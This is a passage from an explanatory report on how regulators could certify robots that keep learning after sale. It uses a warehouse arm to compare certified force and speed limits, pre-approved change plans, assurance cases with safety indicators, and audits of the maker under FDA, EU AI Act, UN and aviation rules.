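An authority could certify only the parts that constrain the policy. For the arm, these are the force limiter, the scanner, the speed limiter and the fallback controller. The maker could then introduce the 55-newton grip this afternoon and a 50-newton grip tomorrow without outside review. Of the five schemes, only this one could easily accommodate a policy that changes every ten seconds. The higher speed would need a new certificate because it changes a certified part.

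The evidence would have to show that the limits hold whatever the policy commands, because tests with only the current policy would not cover the policies the robot learns later.

Makers already sell collaborative robot arms with certified limits on force and speed, and customers load programs that the maker never sees. The certificate covers only the arm's safety functions, so whoever installs the arm still has to assess the finished workplace with its tools and objects. Another precedent is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control afterwards, without any model of what the pilot was trying to achieve. An aviation standard, ASTM F3269, describes a similar arrangement for limiting what complex functions can do during flight.

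Standards for industrial equipment also recognise the idea. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report on AI and functional safety, covers using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. It warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. It also warns that continuous reinforcement can overemphasise common data at the expense of rare, critical conditions. An arm that handles a hundred thousand boxes but encounters a person's hand only three times would have this problem. Both warnings support keeping the certified part out of the learning loop.

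According to EASA (2026), an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, a robot's policy wouldn't need a certificate if the limits checked everything dangerous it could do.

Limits on a robot's force and speed can't prevent every kind of harm. A limit of 65 newtons may protect fingers, but a grip of 55 newtons could shatter a glass jar and cut the person who picks up the pieces. The policy might also learn to stack boxes in a way that saves time but lets the pile topple an hour later, even though the arm never exceeded its force or speed limit.

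Engineers can add limits, such as a maximum stack height or a lower force for glass. Tightening a single limit to cover every hazard doesn't work. A cap of 30 newtons might protect thin jars, but the arm needs about 39 newtons to hold a two-kilogram box even on a clean surface. A learned filter could recognise jars and unstable stacks, but then the authority would be certifying a neural network again. Engineers can also keep the hazard out of the workplace by sending glass to a different aisle.

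Certified limits therefore work best for hazards that a sensor can measure in time to prevent harm. For other hazards, someone still has to examine the policy itself.

### Approving changes in advance

A *change plan* describes the changes a maker may make to a product after sale and how the maker will test each one. The authority approves the plan together with the product, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for changes that follow the plan.

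The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme of this kind. Congress wrote change plans for medical devices into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. In 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan.

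A plan for the arm might let the usual grip force range from 35 to 60 newtons on cardboard boxes of up to three kilograms. It could require 2,000 test grips without a crushed box before each release, enough to show with 95% confidence that the crushing rate is below about 0.15%. The plan would also list the other skills to retest and the results that force a return to the old version. If the 55-newton grip met these conditions, the maker could release it without further approval.

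Including higher speeds in the plan would have little benefit. Reviewers would want evidence that 0.8 metres per second is safe before agreeing to any speed up to that limit, and with that evidence they could certify the higher limit itself. Change plans are more useful where each update needs new evidence, such as when the arm learns to handle a new type of packaging.

Robots are harder to retest than much medical software. A company whose software reads scans can run a new version on the same stored scans as the old one and count the errors. A robot arm's recordings don't show what would have happened if the arm had acted differently, so its maker needs new physical trials or a good simulator for every release. This testing may make a plan for updates expensive to follow, even if the plan is easy to approve.

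Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar idea. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker set out at the first conformity assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment. This seems to suit the arm, but the article stopped applying to machinery in July 2026, when the EU moved machinery to the Act's other product list.

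Article 43(4) still covers products that stayed on the original list, such as medical devices. A learning surgical robot could benefit from it once the high-risk rules for such products apply in August 2028, but a learning warehouse arm could not. The amended Act also lists the kinds of AI that an assessment body can seek approval to assess, including AI that learns from its environment, but the list's product codes no longer include machinery.

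The rules that the Commission must now write for machinery could require a maker to write a change plan without giving it Article 43(4)'s assurance that following the plan avoids a new assessment. The rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for technical documentation, which includes a description of any changes the maker has determined in advance, and for quality management, which includes procedures for handling modifications.

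Machinery law also exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. This is a weaker safeguard than the FDA's scheme, because manufacturers assess most machines themselves and nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), some national authorities wanted a stricter rule, under which any software update affecting safety would lead to a new conformity assessment if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen it in the original risk assessment. Under the final law, a change counts as substantial only if it also requires certain new protective measures.

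Nobody can foresee everything a robot will learn, but a good plan can require ordinary assessment for anything it doesn't cover. The arm's plan covers cardboard boxes, for example, but the learner may discover that pushing a box against a neighbouring one gives a better hold. This works only if the maker notices that the policy has begun to do something new, which is the harder part because a neural network produces no list of its new behaviours.

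Plans can also fail by being vague. A plan to "improve grasping" would allow almost anything, and a series of small permitted changes could add up to a large one. Reviewers should therefore insist on measurable bounds and on a comparison between the updated version and the one they first approved.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The arm's case might start with the claim that it won't injure people in the aisle. Narrower claims would support that one, for example that the scanner detects people in time and that a collision at 0.5 metres per second wouldn't cause serious injury. Each needs evidence, such as test results or a calculation. A certificate could cover the argument and remain valid as long as the evidence still supports it.

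UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, takes this approach. It requires a safety case and independent assessment but doesn't set a pass mark for safety. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether claims in the case still hold. If one claim is that people come within ten centimetres of the moving arm at most once in 100 hours, and fleet records show five times that rate, the claim is wrong and the maker has to respond.

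For the stronger grip, the maker would revise the claims about crushed boxes and retest the ones about trapped fingers. The higher speed would affect many more claims, because the arm would take longer to stop, hit harder and leave people less time to move away. An assurance case therefore gives a reason to ask for more evidence for some updates than for others. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which link claims to monitoring data so that engineers can revise the argument throughout a system's life.

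Researchers at the University of York have produced AMLAS, a more detailed method for learned components. Engineers work through six stages, from defining what the component must do for safety to deploying it, with an argument and evidence for each. In 2025, members of the same group adapted it for reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. Both methods concentrate on building the case for a component before its release. If a robot changes in service, engineers would need to repeat at least some of the stages for every version.

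The trucking company Aurora set a commercial precedent in 2025, when it announced that it had completed its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and then began running them. Aurora made that decision itself, since US regulators don't certify vehicles before sale. It also updated the trucks' software through releases rather than letting it learn on its own as they drove.

Critics can fairly object that monitoring detects harm only after it has occurred. Suppose raising the arm's speed increases collisions with people from one per 10,000 hours to one per 1,000. A fleet of 96 arms would then have its first collision after about ten hours on average. Counting collisions would eventually reveal the higher rate, but only after the arms had hit people.

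Makers can do better by counting events that come before harm. Suppose someone's hand comes within ten centimetres of a moving arm about 100 times for every collision. The fleet would have about one such approach per hour before the update and ten per hour after it. An alarm that goes off at six approaches in an hour would detect the change within the first hour about 92% of the time. The chance that an arm had already hit someone in that hour would be about 9%.

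This reply depends on the ratio staying at 100 to one, and a faster arm could easily change it. People might reach towards the arm as often as before but have less time to pull back. Collisions would then rise while close approaches stayed the same, and the alarm would never go off. The maker would have to recheck the ratio whenever an update changed how the arm moves near people. Because the maker also chooses the indicators and the alarm levels, an assessor should have the power to suspend the certificate.

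### Auditing the maker

An authority could also certify the organisation that makes the updates. Auditors would examine how the organisation assesses risks, tests releases, records versions and responds to incidents. If its procedures were good enough, the organisation could approve both of the arm's updates itself. It would keep the evidence for each update, and auditors could inspect a sample of it.

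UN rules for vehicles use this approach for software updates. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a carmaker needs a certificate for its update management system, valid for at most three years. The company must determine whether each update affects the vehicle's approved characteristics and, if so, return to the approval authority. Under a similar rule, the arm's maker could release the 55-newton grip on its own but would need permission for the higher speed. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, likewise combines requirements for the vehicle with an audit of the maker's safety management.

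Audits can detect problems that tests of a single robot would miss, such as the lack of formal incident reporting that Gruendel alleges at Figure AI. This approach also scales well, since the authority doesn't have to study every version.

But a company can follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous policy. Waymo's August 2025 update created the school-bus fault through an interaction between two parts of the software, which a check of the paperwork might easily have missed. Audits also happen at intervals, and a learning fleet could run thousands of versions between them.

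A robot's maker would remain responsible for new policies even if it automated their release. If a program tests each new policy and sends those that pass to the fleet, the maker has still decided to release them, because it chose the tests and the pass marks. In aviation, the FAA similarly holds the designer and developer responsible for an AI system's performance.

### Combining the schemes

The schemes can cover different parts of the same robot. For the arm, it would make sense to certify fixed limits on force and speed, and a frozen version of any learned software that detects people. A change plan would cover the packing policy. The maker would keep an assurance case for the whole arm, and auditors would check that the maker follows the plan and reports what the indicators show.

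Under this arrangement, the maker could release the 55-newton grip after the tests in the plan, and the force limiter would protect people's fingers if the tests had missed something. The maker would submit the higher speed to the authority as a change to a certified limit. If reports of close approaches rose after either update, the maker would have to slow the arms down or restore the old version while it investigated.

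A component can't be frozen and also update itself during work, so the maker has to choose between the two for each component. An audit of the company can't replace tests of the speed limiter, because a well-run company's limiter can still fail.

When the work is divided, each assessor may assume that someone else has dealt with a hazard. Those who certify the force limiter may consider only fingers, and those who review the change plan may consider only cardboard boxes, so nobody considers glass jars. The assurance case should therefore list every known hazard and the part of the arrangement that controls it. An independent assessor can then look for hazards with no control listed.

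By August 2028, EU machinery law will combine parts of several schemes: fixed limits on safety functions, quality management and monitoring after sale. The EU has also told the Commission to publish guidance by September 2027 on monitoring plans under the AI Act. It is still unclear whether a regulator will let makers update a policy more freely in return for meeting all these requirements.

### How close has anyone come?

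None of the closest examples amounts to certification of a robot that keeps learning. Certified collaborative arms can run a learning policy, but their certificates cover only the safety functions. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically, but medical software that reads scans has no moving body that could injure someone. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that kept adapting in flight to compensate for simulated damage. Those were research flights with a trained pilot on board, and they didn't lead to a certificate for ordinary use.

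EU law may now offer a way to gather the missing evidence. The AI Act's new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before it goes on sale. The maker must agree a test plan with a national authority, and participants must generally give informed consent. Tests can last six months and be extended once for another six. The Act's ordinary testing rules require that people be able to reverse the system's decisions. Article 60a omits this condition, which a robot couldn't meet if, for example, it had crushed a box.

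Such a test could let the maker of the warehouse arm measure how its policy changes over several months and whether the indicators give enough warning. The test wouldn't authorise learning after sale, and the participating workers' consent wouldn't cover an electrician who walks in unexpectedly.

Certification could follow aviation's approach to unfamiliar technology and start where failures do little harm. The FAA proposes gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones before using it for more critical functions. For robots, the equivalent might be an arm in a fenced cell that is allowed to change only its grip, so that the worst likely result of a bad update is a crushed box.
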